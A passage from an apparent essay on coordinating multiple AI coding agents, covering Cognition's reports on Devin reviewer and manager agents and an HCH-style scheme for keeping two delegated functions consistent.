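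In one of them, a fresh agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58% of them severe. This works best when the reviewer knows nothing about how the code came about, although the same ignorance is a handicap when a fresh copy has to continue the work. The reviewer benefits partly because it questions things Devin had accepted and partly because models reason less well over a long context. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer running on a different model, so the report doesn't show that a copy is the best choice. Like his earlier post, it is an account of experience by someone whose company sells these systems.

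Cognition also lets one Devin manage others. The managers gave overly detailed orders about code they had little information about, and they assumed that the agents under them had information that only the manager had seen. This false assumption resembles the overconfidence that Savitsky and colleagues found between friends. Agents also didn't share useful discoveries with one another unless the developers had arranged for it. Yan attributes this to training that never required such sharing.

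HCH already resembles the arrangement with one writer, because the parent composes the answer. The parent could write both the discount and tax functions itself and use the other copies only for advice, but then it would be doing most of the work in its own fifteen minutes. It could also ask for the discount function first and send it to the copy working on tax, which could then see how the discount function rounds and how it handles an empty order. This takes longer, and with a hundred functions the last copy would have too much to read.

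A parent could also settle the choices beforehand by asking one copy to list those the two functions share, then deciding each one and sending the same list to both. A list of ten two-way choices would be short. If a copy then meets an eleventh, it can send back a question instead of a function, and the parent can decide and start both tasks again. But the copy has to notice that it is making a choice. If it has always rounded half a penny up, it may not realize that the other function could round down.
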